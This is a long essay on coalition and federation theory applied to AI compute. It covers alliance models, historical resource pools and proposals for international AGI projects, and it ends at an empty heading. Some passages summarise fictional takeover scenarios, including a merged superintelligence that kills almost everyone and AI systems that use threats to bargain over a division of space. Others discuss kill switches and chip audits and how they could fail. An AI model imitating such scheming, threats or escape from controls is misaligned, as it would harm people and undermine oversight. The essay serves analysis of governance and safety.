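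Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. By October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

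These positions conflict less than they seem, because talking about safety differs from agreeing on a pace. A 2014 government statement already lets companies exchange technical information about cyberattacks but, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, it does not necessarily cover the speed of development or the timing of releases. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's competition division, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a debate, still under way in November, over whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

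Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined danger levels, but considers it unlikely in the near term. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. The law would also bind developers that never agreed to hold back, as the Texas quotas bound every well in the field, but not developers in other countries.

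## Which alliances form, and whether they last

Rivals sometimes cooperate to gain at someone else's expense. Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, for example, came with measures to keep Chinese developers behind. An alliance is an agreement among independent actors to support one another, and any member can leave it. It forms if the members expect to gain more together than apart, and it lasts only while no outsider can make one of them a better offer.

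### Coalitions just large enough to win

Suppose five actors hold all the world's compute: A has 35%, B 25%, C 20%, D 12% and E 8%. Any group with more than half can dictate how to divide the whole stock. Five of these groups are minimal winning coalitions, meaning that they would lose their majority if any one member left.

| Coalition | Combined compute | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60% | C, D, E |
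| B, C, D | 57% | A, E |
| A, C | 55% | B, D, E |
| A, D, E | 55% | B, C |
| B, C, E | 53% | A, D |

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that when winners can gain only what losers lose, actors form coalitions just large enough to win. A member that the coalition doesn't need would take a share of the winnings and add nothing. Here, Riker's size principle predicts a coalition of B, C and E, whose 53% is the smallest possible majority. If members share the winnings in proportion to their compute, B gets 47% of the total there, compared with 44% alongside C and D and 42% alongside A. C and E also do better in this coalition than in any other winning one. The largest actor gets nothing because its partners would have to give it a large share of the winnings.

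That result depends on the proportional sharing. B and C are interchangeable in this game, since either can give A a majority, and D and E are interchangeable too. The same coalitions would win if A had three votes, B and C two each, D and E one each, and a majority took five. Every minimal winning coalition has exactly five of those votes. If its members share the winnings in proportion to those votes, A gets 60% in any such coalition it joins, B or C gets 40%, and D or E gets 20%. No actor then has a reason to prefer one of these coalitions to another, and A's share is no larger than its contribution justifies.

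### Why every division can be overturned

Suppose that A and C agree to divide 100 units of compute, with 55 for A and 45 for C. B then offers C 50 and D 5, and keeps 45 for itself. All three gain, so C leaves A. A then offers B an even split, which gives B 50 instead of 45. But A could get 55 by going back to C, which now has nothing and would accept 45. Every member of each new coalition gains, yet the actors return to the original division.

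Game theorists call a division stable in this sense if no group could break away and make all its members better off. The set of such divisions is the core, and in this game it is empty. A and B would overturn any division that gave them less than 100 units between them, and so would A and C. Both pairs can have 100 units at the same time only if A has everything, and then B, C and D would join to take it away.

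If it took two-thirds of the compute to dictate terms, the core would no longer be empty, but the only division in it would give all 100 units to A. B, C, D and E together hold 65%, just short of the threshold, so every winning coalition would need A, which could replace any partner that demanded a share.

Real alliances don't change every week, because switching takes time and damages a reputation for reliability. AI systems might be able to stop the bidding. If B, C and E ran programs that could read one another's code and commit to rejecting outside offers, A couldn't lure any of them away. But A could do the same with C, so the two coalitions would race to commit first.

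### When a larger alliance pays

The size principle assumes that a bare majority wins everything. In the contest success function, the winnings depend instead on *m*, the decisiveness of conflict. With *m* = 1, a coalition with 53% of the compute wins 53% of the prize, so its members gain nothing by joining forces. With *m* = 2, it wins 56%.

If members again share in proportion to their compute, a coalition with a fraction *s* of the total gives each member its own compute multiplied by

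*s*/(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

when *m* is 2. This multiplier is highest when *s* is about 0.71. A larger coalition would win more often but leave less to take from outsiders. A, B and D, with 72%, come closest to the best size. B can expect 30 units there, compared with 26 alongside C and E. The largest actor is now a desirable ally, while C and E are left out. Riker himself expected larger coalitions when actors were unsure how much strength they needed to win.

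### Three accounts of choosing sides

In coalition games, every actor is equally willing to work with every other, but scholars of international relations give more weight to fear. *Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2024) describes how states "balance" against a rival that threatens to become overwhelmingly powerful, by building up their own strength or forming alliances. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that balancing tends to restore the balance of power whenever something disturbs it.

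Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against the most threatening power, which may not be the strongest. In his account, a threat depends on total strength, distance, the ability to attack and apparent intentions. This explains why most rich countries sided with the United States during the Cold War even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. In his study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, Walt found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, in which a state allies with the power that threatens it.

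Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that Walt had looked only at states trying to protect themselves. States that want more than they have may join the likely winner for a share of the spoils. Mussolini, for example, declared war on France and Britain in June 1940, when France was already close to defeat.

The accounts predict different sides for the same five actors.

| Account | Predicted sides | Compute on each side |
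|---|---|---|
| Size principle | B, C, E against A, D | 53% and 47% |
| Balancing against the strongest | B, C, D, E against A | 65% and 35% |
| Balancing against the most threatening, if that is B | A, C, D, E against B | 75% and 25% |
| Joining the likely winner, if that is A | A, D, E against B, C, with others following | 55% and 45% at first |

In the last case, an actor's bargaining power depends on when it joins. Once D has joined A, they hold 47%, and E can demand a lot in return for the last few points they need for a majority. An actor that waits until A's side has a majority can demand much less.

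The United States may already be too strong for other countries to balance, even together. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, it had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of linked AI chips) in May 2025, while China had 15%. If every other country allied with China, they would still hold only about a quarter. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain, but Segal doubts that they can catch up if the leading models keep needing enormous amounts of energy, chips and money.

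This calculation treats the United States as a single actor, but its government and companies can disagree. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while still using Claude in its operations in Iran. If American developers make their own decisions, their alliances with each other and with foreign governments could matter a great deal. Segal also warns that the companies could cut weaker states off from compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A small state might respond by finding a second supplier, which is a form of balancing, or by giving in to the first.

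### How often balancing has prevented hegemony

Most of the evidence for balancing used to come from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked at eight other cases covering more than 2,000 years. It found no general tendency towards balance, and a single power often came to dominate. The systems in the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), include ancient Assyria, Greece, Rome, India and China.

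One reason balancing fails is that it takes effort and also benefits states that do not take part. Suppose that stopping A takes 20 units of effort and would save B, C, D and E 10 units each. If the four split the effort equally, each gains 5. If E stays out and the other three go ahead, E gains the full 10 and they gain only about 3.3 each. Each state would therefore rather leave the work to the others, and if all four do so, nobody stops A.

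The conquest of China by the state of Qin is the closest historical case. Qin's six main rivals knew the danger and repeatedly formed alliances against it. Qin broke these up with separate deals and bribes, and states that had joined an alliance often attacked their own allies for land. Five of them launched a final joint attack in 241 BCE, which failed. Qin then conquered all six one at a time between 230 and 221 BCE, ending with Qi, which had stayed out of the joint attack and fell almost without a fight.

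Qin also governed the territory it conquered, so each conquest gave it more soldiers and taxes for the next. Wohlforth and his co-authors considered this ability important because many conquerors could win territory but not administer it. An AI system that can copy itself might easily administer what it takes over, and its rivals might have only months to organise, whereas Qin's rivals had more than a century.

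*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Sangiovanni, 2009), a published comment, disputed the conclusions. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva review essay on four books about the subject, argues that the strong version of the theory cannot survive the evidence but that a weak version might. States may well try to balance against a stronger power, as Qin's rivals did, and fail. For compute, this means that rivals who fear a leader may still not stop it.

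### Predicting who sides with whom

Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett tried to predict which countries would ally with each other in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). They scored each pair of countries on how well they would get along, based on religion, ethnic conflict, border disputes, type of government and recent wars. A country is under strain if it shares a side with enemies or opposes friends, and large countries cause more strain than small ones. Countries switch sides one at a time to reduce their own strain until none can reduce it further. The theory is named for a landscape in which each point is a possible arrangement of countries and its height is the total strain. Each switch moves the arrangement downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley.

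If the five holders of compute all dislike one another equally, each one's strain is the combined compute of the others on its side. Total strain, weighted by size, is lowest when the two sides split the compute as evenly as possible, with A and D against B, C and E. But two other arrangements, A and B against the rest and A and C against the rest, are also stable because no actor could reduce its strain by switching sides alone. Early alliances can therefore decide the outcome even when they no longer suit everyone.

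Axelrod and Bennett applied the method to seventeen European countries, using data from 1936. The countries could split into two sides in 65,536 ways, but the method found only two stable arrangements. The one with less strain matched the sides of the Second World War except for Poland and Portugal. Axelrod and other colleagues later applied a similar method to nine computer companies that were choosing between rival standards for the Unix operating system in 1988. They assumed that a company wants to join a large alliance but avoid its closest competitors. The predictions came close to the groups that formed, one around AT&T and Sun and the other around IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard.

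These results are less impressive than they appear, because the researchers already knew how the war had turned out when they chose the sources of friendship and hostility, and because there are only two cases. The physicist Serge Galam argued in *Comment on “A landscape theory of aggregation”* (1998) that the model does not yield most of the results claimed for it. Hatamian showed in *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players* that the model no longer places Portugal on the German side if countries may stay neutral, or if the model accounts for distance. This is an improvement, since Portugal was neutral, but it also means that a prediction can depend on details the modeller chose.

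The Unix case is probably a better guide to alliances among AI developers than the war is. Companies that share a technical standard can all gain from a larger market, so a bigger alliance has more to divide. The five actors in the coalition game, by contrast, fight over a fixed stock. *Alliance Formation in Standard Setting* (Coenen and Gröndahl, 2006) uses the core to work out when standard-setting alliances are stable. AI developers could form similar alliances, for example around software for a new chip, to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. An alliance to secure a fixed supply of chips would be more like the coalition game.

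### Why trade may hold alliances together

In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, Jackson and Nei (2014) examined whether a network of purely military alliances can be stable. They call a network stable if it meets three conditions. No country and its allies can successfully attack another country. No two countries could make a successful attack possible by forming a new alliance. Every existing alliance is necessary, because maintaining an alliance takes resources and a country will drop any it can safely do without.

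Jackson and Nei proved that no network containing alliances meets all three conditions. Suppose that A, with 35 units of strength, threatens B, which has 25, and that C defends B with another 20. B would lose to A on its own, but B and C together are safe. Because B depends on C, C is the ally A most wants to recruit. A can offer C an alliance, which would give the two of them 55 units against B's 25.

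The only exception is a world with no alliances, which is stable if the weakest country can hold off any two others. E has 8 units against a combined 60 for A and B, so defence would need an advantage of 7.5 to 1 for E to hold them off. The theorem covers any distribution of military strength, so nuclear weapons alone cannot produce a stable network of alliances.

Trade changes the result in two ways. Countries keep alliances that they do not need for defence, because the trade is worth having, and these extra allies deter attackers. A country also loses a customer and a supplier if it helps to conquer a trading partner, as SpaceX would lose a tenant in Anthropic. In a simple version with identical countries, suppose that each does best with *d* trading partners. If an attacker's share of the spoils is worth no more than the trade it would lose, any network in which every country has *d*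 partners is stable, provided that the advantage of defence is at least

(*d* + 1)/(*d* − 1)

Defenders need an advantage of 2 to 1 when countries have three partners each, but only about 1.2 to 1 when they have ten. If the spoils are worth more than the trade, stability requires a stronger defence, and each country's partners must have few other partners in common, because in a closed bloc where everyone trades with everyone, all of a country's partners can unite against it.

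History fits this pattern at first sight.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% (1816–1950) | 95% (1950–2003) |
| Wars per pair of countries per year | 0.00056 (1820–1959) | 0.00005 (1960–2000) |
| Wars per country per year | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |

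World exports also rose from 7.1% of output in 1950 to 25.3% in 2012. Between 1950 and 2000, neighbouring countries that traded more with each other fought less, and each additional trading partner was associated with about 8% lower odds of a country being at war.

Jackson and Nei warn that these figures do not show that trade caused the peace, since incomes, democracy and military technology changed over the same decades. The 8% estimate is also statistically weak, and no longer significant once they allow for lasting differences between countries. The timing fits poorly too, because exports were already 11.9% of world output in 1913, shortly before the First World War. They had only recovered to about that level by 1973, but wars were already much rarer in the 1950s and 1960s.

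Alliances may also encourage trade. *Quantifying dynamical spillover in co-evolving multiplex networks* shows that two states are considerably more likely to start trading once they have formed an alliance. The evidence on whether trade reduces conflict is mixed. *Militarism and globalization* cites studies in which it did and others in which it sharpened rivalry between great powers, especially where governments tried to keep competitors out of their markets. Jackson and Nei also cite a finding that when a country trades more with third countries, war with any particular partner becomes more likely, because the country depends less on that partner. By the same logic, a developer that rents compute from many suppliers is less vulnerable to any one of them, but also has less reason to care what happens to that supplier.

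The theorem about military alliances is therefore stronger than the evidence about trade. It also assumes that each country's strength stays fixed, which is a poor approximation when the stock of compute triples in a year. A stable set of AI alliances could easily have a vulnerable member a few months later.

### When the strong trade only with one another

Trade can also leave weaker parties out without any agreement to exclude them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI systems buy from one another. Each agent spends fixed shares of its money on its own products and on those of the others. It recovers the money it spends on others' products only if others buy from it. An agent's long-run payoff is the amount of money it ends up holding multiplied by the benefit it gets from each dollar it spends.

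With two agents, trade happens only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. If B spends all its money on A's products, A could buy only from itself and gradually collect all the money. If A also spends all its money on B's products, it ends up with half the money, so B's products must give it at least twice as much benefit per dollar to make up for the loss.

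With more agents, it can be better to buy from a good customer than from the best supplier. In one example, an agent gets a benefit of 9.8 per dollar from one supplier and 1 per dollar from another. The first supplier spends only 1% of its money on the agent's products, while the second spends half. The agent does best to spend all its money with the second. It then ends up with about 27% of all the money in the long run, compared with about 3% if it buys from the first.

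Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI systems and two people. Every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI system than from either person. An AI system therefore never buys from a person, because it could spend the same dollar on its own products, get more for it and keep the money. If people buy from the AI systems, their money never comes back. Someone who spends 10% of their remaining money on AI products each round has 35% of the starting amount left after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. In equilibrium, the AI systems trade only with each other or with themselves, people do the same, and people gain nothing from superintelligence.

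The result in the model resembles an alliance that excludes people, although nobody threatens or conspires against them. People keep their own separate economy only because the model contains no scarce resource that both they and the AI systems need. If both had to buy electricity from the same grid, the AI systems could outbid people and leave them worse off than before.

The conclusion depends on strong assumptions: the total amount of money is fixed, spending patterns never change, the thousandth purchase is worth as much as the first, and agents care only about the long run. The most doubtful is that a dollar always buys more from an AI system than from a person, because in an ordinary market people could lower their prices until their work was worth buying.

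Suppose an AI system can write 100 pages or inspect 10 machines in an hour, while a person can write one page or inspect one machine. The system is better at both, but it gives up 10 pages of writing for each inspection, while the person gives up only one. If the system gives the person 5 pages for each inspection, both gain. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, gives even a much stronger AI system a reason to trade with people. Trade does not guarantee people a living, because the price of an inspection could fall below the cost of the food and energy a person needs.

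The result also changes if some money flows back to people for other reasons, such as taxes or dividends. If people spend 30% of their money on AI products each round, and 10% of the AI systems' money returns to people as tax, people end up with a quarter of all the money instead of none. But someone would have to be able to collect that tax from the stronger side.

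## Federations that pool a resource under common rules

Collecting such a tax requires an authority that the stronger side has agreed to obey or cannot escape, and a federation has one. A federation's members give up some of the independence that allies keep, usually because they expect to gain from sharing something that each would otherwise have to own.

### What pooling saves

Suppose four actors each use 100 units of compute on average. Each actor's demand has a standard deviation of 20, and each keeps a reserve of two standard deviations, or 40 units, so that it runs short about 2% of the time. Separately, they hold 160 units in reserve. If they share their reserves and their demands are independent, one member's high demand often coincides with another's low demand. The combined demand then has a standard deviation of √(4 × 20²) = 40, and a reserve of 80 gives the same protection. If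 their demands rise and fall exactly together, the combined standard deviation is 80 and they still need 160 units.

Most cases lie in between. For *n* members with standard deviation *σ* and the same correlation *ρ* between every pair,

reserve = 2*σ* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

| Correlation between members | Reserve the four need together | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 106 | 54 |
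| 0.5 | 126 | 34 |
| 1 | 160 | 0 |

Even when members' demands are independent, pooling cuts the total capacity they need by only 14%, from 560 to 480. But this kind of gain gives members a reason to stay. Each member needs 28 units of reserve in a pool of two, 23 in a pool of three and 20 in a pool of four, so no smaller group does better by leaving. In the earlier coalition game, where actors fought over a fixed stock, some group could always do better by breaking away.

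Each member still has a reason to cheat. If one of the four withholds its 20 units, the pool's reserve drops to 60 and the chance of a shortage rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. That member saves all 20 units but shares the extra risk with the other three. If all four withhold their units, the pool runs short half the time. A pool therefore needs a rule about contributions and someone to enforce it.

### Whether demand for AI rises and falls together

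Developers publish little about how their loads vary from hour to hour. People use AI mostly while they are awake and at work, so developers with customers in the same countries probably have the same busy hours, which limits what they can save by pooling. A pool that spanned America, Europe and Asia would save more because its members' busy hours would differ. Each developer can also smooth its own load by training models at night, which leaves less for a pool to save.

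Developers' demand for compute can diverge over months. Anthropic grew much faster than planned while Colossus was half idle, and a lease benefited both Anthropic and Colossus's owner. But a new technique that makes extra compute more useful raises every developer's demand at once, and a shortage at TSMC holds all of them back. In 2026 even Google had to rent chips from SpaceX. The correlation in demand is probably modest for daily use and high in the long shortages that give rivals the strongest reasons to fight. Cloud companies also serve many developers from one stock of chips, so developers can get much of the daily saving from pooling through ordinary trade.

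Members also gain by sharing the fixed cost of training, and this gain does not depend on when each member is busy. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. If five countries shared one run, each would pay about $1.3 billion instead of $6.6 billion. They warn that such projections are unreliable, and note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026.

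### Riker's federal bargain

William Riker's *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964) describes federation as a bargain between the politicians of independent governments. Those who offer it want to control more territory but are unable or unwilling to conquer it. Those who accept it give up some independence because they need protection from an outside threat or want to share in the gains from a joint expansion. Riker thought both conditions were necessary and looked for them in every federation from the American one onward. The American states of 1787, for example, had British and Spanish territory on their borders and a central government that could not levy taxes.

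Applied to compute, the theory predicts that developers or states will federate if they fear a competitor that is ahead of them and if some strong member wants the others' chips and engineers without seizing them. An accident that frightened everyone might serve as the threat in place of a competitor.

Critics found the conditions too easy to meet, since nearly every state has some foreign enemy. A foreign threat therefore explains little unless the theory also explains why other threatened states did not federate. The political scientist Anthony Birch argued in 1966 that cases such as Nigeria fit the theory only if internal threats counted too. Alfred Stepan pointed out in 1999 that Riker's bargain covers only federations in which separate units come together. It does not cover India or Belgium, which adopted federal systems to hold an existing country together.

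In *Structuring the State* (2006), Daniel Ziblatt asked why Italy became a centralised state and Germany a federation, even though Piedmont and Prussia faced similar conditions when they sought to unite their neighbours. He attributed the difference to how well the smaller states could tax and govern. Most of the Italian ones could not do so effectively, while the German ones could, which gave Prussia partners capable of keeping a bargain.

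The United States and China may lack the capacity to monitor their own AI developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating advanced models, and that China has no evaluator with clear authority either. A federal authority could not rely on members that do not know what their own developers are doing.

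### The electricity pool that became PJM

In the 1920s, Philadelphia Electric, Pennsylvania Power & Light and New Jersey's Public Service Electric & Gas supplied neighbouring areas. Each had a local monopoly, so they competed only weakly. They shared a stronger opponent in Gifford Pinchot, Pennsylvania's governor, who in 1925 proposed a statewide electricity system under close public control. His plan failed, but it gave private companies a reason to show that they could connect their networks themselves.

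A study for the three companies found that sharing would save them an average of more than $3 million a year (PJM, 2021). They signed an agreement on September 27, 1927. The pool began with a 44-mile power line (LaRiccia, Gramlich and Kaplan, *Making Connections*, 2026). Its members shared reserves and ran the cheapest available plants first, whoever owned them. For decades they split the savings from each exchange. If one company could generate a unit for $20 and another would otherwise have spent $30 on it, the buyer paid $25 and each gained $5.

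The companies kept their plants, power lines, customers and profits. Their agreement was a contract that a court could enforce. According to PJM, a department of one member company ran the pool until the 1990s. This suited monopolies that did not compete for customers, but it became harder to defend as federal regulators opened the industry to competition, because that member could favour its own plants. PJM became independent between 1993 and 1997. In 2017 it had more than 20 utilities across 13 states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017). It carries out rules that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves.

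PJM has also shown how badly the assumption of independence can fail. During a storm in December 2022, nearly a quarter of its generating capacity broke down or could not get fuel, because the same cold hit plants across the region. PJM charged the plants' owners about $1.8 billion for not delivering what they had promised, though a settlement later cut the penalties by about a third. Data centres now raise demand across much of the region at once. An auction in December 2025 left PJM about 6.6 gigawatts short of the capacity it wanted for the year starting in June 2027. By then, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had threatened to withdraw his state from PJM.

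The comparison with AI is closest when the pooled resource is electricity. A meter records what each PJM member delivers, and a member that cheats gains some money but no lasting power over the others. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and one that used shared compute for a secret training run could gain a lead that the pool could not reverse.

### The European Coal and Steel Community

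France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years. Coal and steel had supplied all three, and French steelworks depended on coal from Germany's Ruhr valley. After 1945 the Allies limited German steel production and set up an authority to divide Ruhr coal between domestic use and export. By 1950 the United States wanted German industry to recover, so France was losing control over a neighbour that would soon be stronger. West Germany could promise restraint but could not easily bind future governments to it.

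Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common High Authority. France's foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced the plan in May 1950. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the talks, and the six countries signed a treaty in April 1951. The High Authority began work in August 1952, and the common market for coal and steel opened the next year. West Germany gained equal status and an end to the special controls on the Ruhr, while France gained access to Ruhr coal on equal terms.

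The members of the European Coal and Steel Community pooled a market and its rules, but left the mines and mills with their existing owners. They abolished tariffs and quotas between themselves and banned prices that discriminated by nationality. The Community's High Authority could tax production, lend money for investment and fine companies. In a severe shortage, it could also propose how to divide the available coal and steel. National authorities had to collect its fines, and a Court of Justice heard appeals. If two-thirds of the governments agreed, it could withhold money from a government that broke the treaty. An assembly could dismiss the High Authority by a two-thirds vote. The governments kept their armies, their foreign policies and most of their taxes.

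The arrangement was weaker in practice than on paper. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked for the power to set production quotas, and the governments refused. Steelmakers from the six countries had also formed an export cartel in 1953, much as some of them had between the wars. The Community was also not the only reason France and Germany stayed at peace, since American troops were stationed in Germany and both countries feared the Soviet Union. Those conditions fit Riker's idea of an outside threat quite well.

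The European Coal and Steel Community addressed a commitment problem that looks much like the one in AI. Germany's recovery threatened France less once French officials could see German output and had a say in the rules for it. But steel output was easier to monitor than compute use, because inspectors could count tonnes of steel and a new steelworks took years to build, while a developer can change what its chips are computing in minutes.

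### The West Indies Federation

Ten British colonies in the Caribbean formed a federation in January 1958, intending to become independent together, but it lasted just over four years. Jamaica had more than half the population but only 17 of the 45 seats in the federal House of Representatives. The federal government could not levy an income tax for its first five years and relied on fixed contributions from the islands, which never agreed on a full customs union or free movement. The federation was too weak to do much for its largest members, Jamaica and Trinidad, but seemed likely to become strong enough to harm their interests. Jamaicans worried about future federal taxes and interference with their industrial policy, and Trinidadians worried about migration from poorer islands.

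In September 1961, 54% of Jamaican voters chose to leave the West Indies Federation. Trinidad's leader, Eric Williams, remarked that "one from ten leaves nought" and took his island out too. Britain dissolved the federation in May 1962. The case fits Riker's account, because Britain still defended the islands and each larger island could become independent alone. The islands also had little to pool. Jamaica and Trinidad are about a thousand miles apart, and many of the islands sold sugar or bananas to the same buyers, so several often had bad years at once.

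### Designs for AI

The Oxford blueprint is for what Abecassis and colleagues call "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some chips but cannot keep up with the leading developers on their own. These countries fall behind without American or Chinese systems, but if they buy them, the supplier can cut them off. The blueprint proposes a few shared research centres to which members contribute money, chips, data or staff. A member's access to the resulting models could depend on its contribution. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

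Chips are the weaker part of the plan. The five European "gigafactories" it mentions would each have at least 100,000 advanced chips by 2027, or at least half a million in total. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Each of the newer chips will be equivalent to more than one H100, so the partnership might manage a large training run, but serving hundreds of millions of people would take many more chips. American companies would also supply much of the hardware, so the US government could slow the project.

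Some proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, each has one vote, and scientists publish what they find. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, which built a global satellite communications system, is a better model because AGI will mostly have commercial uses. The United States held about 61% of Intelsat under the interim agreements of 1964. It accepted less control as other countries joined, and permanent agreements in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%.

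Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed plan for this, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. Countries that joined the ban but not the project would get cheap access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that did neither would lose all AI-related trade.

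In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, an American and a Chinese superintelligence have each helped their country prepare for war. In 2029 they propose that both countries replace them with a common successor, Consensus-1. It is supposedly built to want everyone to flourish, but it inherits the goals of its two predecessors. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. Because the two systems give up their separate existence, the deal merges their goals and creates a singleton.

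AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) comes closer to a federation. Three systems keep their separate goals and build Consensus-1 to enforce a division of outer space. Elara-3, which serves the United States and its allies, accepts a quarter, another system gets a quarter, and the third gets half. The scenario's author compares this to people who accept a government because each wants protection from theft by the others. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty serving many nations. Both ran into problems, and he does not know whether that reflects reality or his own lack of imagination. The scenario is an argument about incentives, and its characters' easy agreement is not evidence that real systems would agree.

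### Checking who has the chips

The Oxford blueprint needs little verification because it lets members keep training their own models. Members mainly have to confirm that each has contributed what it promised. The other designs depend on a ban or a limit, so someone has to find the chips and determine what they are being used for.

The most detailed plan for such a federation comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which recommends that the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how auditors would track the chips. Few companies design or make advanced chips, so auditors could follow each new chip from the factory. They would find existing chips through sales records and the power use of large sites, then move them to licensed data centres that both countries inspect.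 The planners estimate that they could trace 98.5% of the total, and that a country would need more than ten years to turn the hidden remainder into a decisive advantage.

That remainder, 1.5% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, is 225,000, about as many chips as Colossus 1 contained when Anthropic rented it. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold every year, then after four years the hidden chips could do what the entire world stock could do at the start. Progress would probably be slower for a small secret team with little compute for experiments, so the ten-year estimate could still be right. But it depends on how fast methods improve, which inspectors cannot measure.

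The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects to the whole approach of counting and capping AI like a class of weapons, because it regards AI as a general-purpose capability. This criticism is strong against any plan to count models or skills, but weaker against a plan to count chips, which are physical, expensive and made in very few places.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. Chatham House judged enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries. The two countries have since agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the Institute for Progress recommends that the American government use it to prepare verification measures.

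### Enforcing the rules

A federation can enforce many rules by excluding members that break them. In the pooling example, an expelled member would have to hold 40 units in reserve instead of 20, so the threat of expulsion deters any breach that gains the member less than 20 units. The organization proposed in the Oxford blueprint could likewise withhold its models from members that break its rules. The threat of exclusion can enforce rules on contributions and fees, but it would not deter a member that expected to build a superintelligence on its own.

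Forethought's plan is meant to make that physically difficult. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the centres. The project would also encrypt the trained model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to act together to unlock them.

Both devices have weaknesses. The model has to be unlocked on the chips while it runs, and a government that controls the building could try to copy it then. A founder that can use a kill switch alone can threaten to stop the project whenever it loses a vote. If several founders must agree to use the switch, they may act too late. The devices would work best against a slow takeover that the other founders could see coming.

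Consensus-1 would be much harder to defy, because the treaty requires new chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year in the 2026 scenario. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut high-speed cables so that the remaining chips cannot train models. They then replace the cable cuts with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors check each server for training. The author finds it plausible that the deal would collapse before Consensus-1 was in place.

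### Dividing the compute

Members can divide a pool by what they contributed, by population, in equal shares or by bargaining strength. The Oxford blueprint leans towards contribution, which gives rich countries a reason to join but leaves poor ones with little. Forethought's plan mixes these rules. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% together, and buyers 23%. The last 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it in equal parts and half by population. If every member of the United Nations qualified, each would get about 0.03% from the equal half, and India would get a further 0.9% for its population. Equity pays a return but does not guarantee anyone compute in a shortage.

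The voting rule may give less protection than it appears to. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52%. But companies could buy into the 23% and would have no vote. If they bought all of it and the votes attached to it lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would reach two-thirds alone. The only real check would then be the plan's second requirement, the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would still let any four of the nine block a major decision. Most other decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them by itself.

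Giving the largest member fewer votes would risk driving it out. Jamaica had over half the people in the West Indies Federation but only 38% of the seats, and it left. According to the Oxford blueprint, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, so 52% of the votes is already a concession. A voting rule that looks fair to the smaller members also has to leave the largest one better off staying than leaving.

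The three systems in the 2026 scenario divide space by bargaining strength. The two that care little about Earth can threaten destruction more credibly than Elara-3, so they get more than their power would justify. People outside the talks have a say only through Elara-3. The deal falls well short of the standard set by the long-lived communities Ostrom studied, where the people who used a resource helped write its rules.

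### Whether the enforcer becomes a singleton

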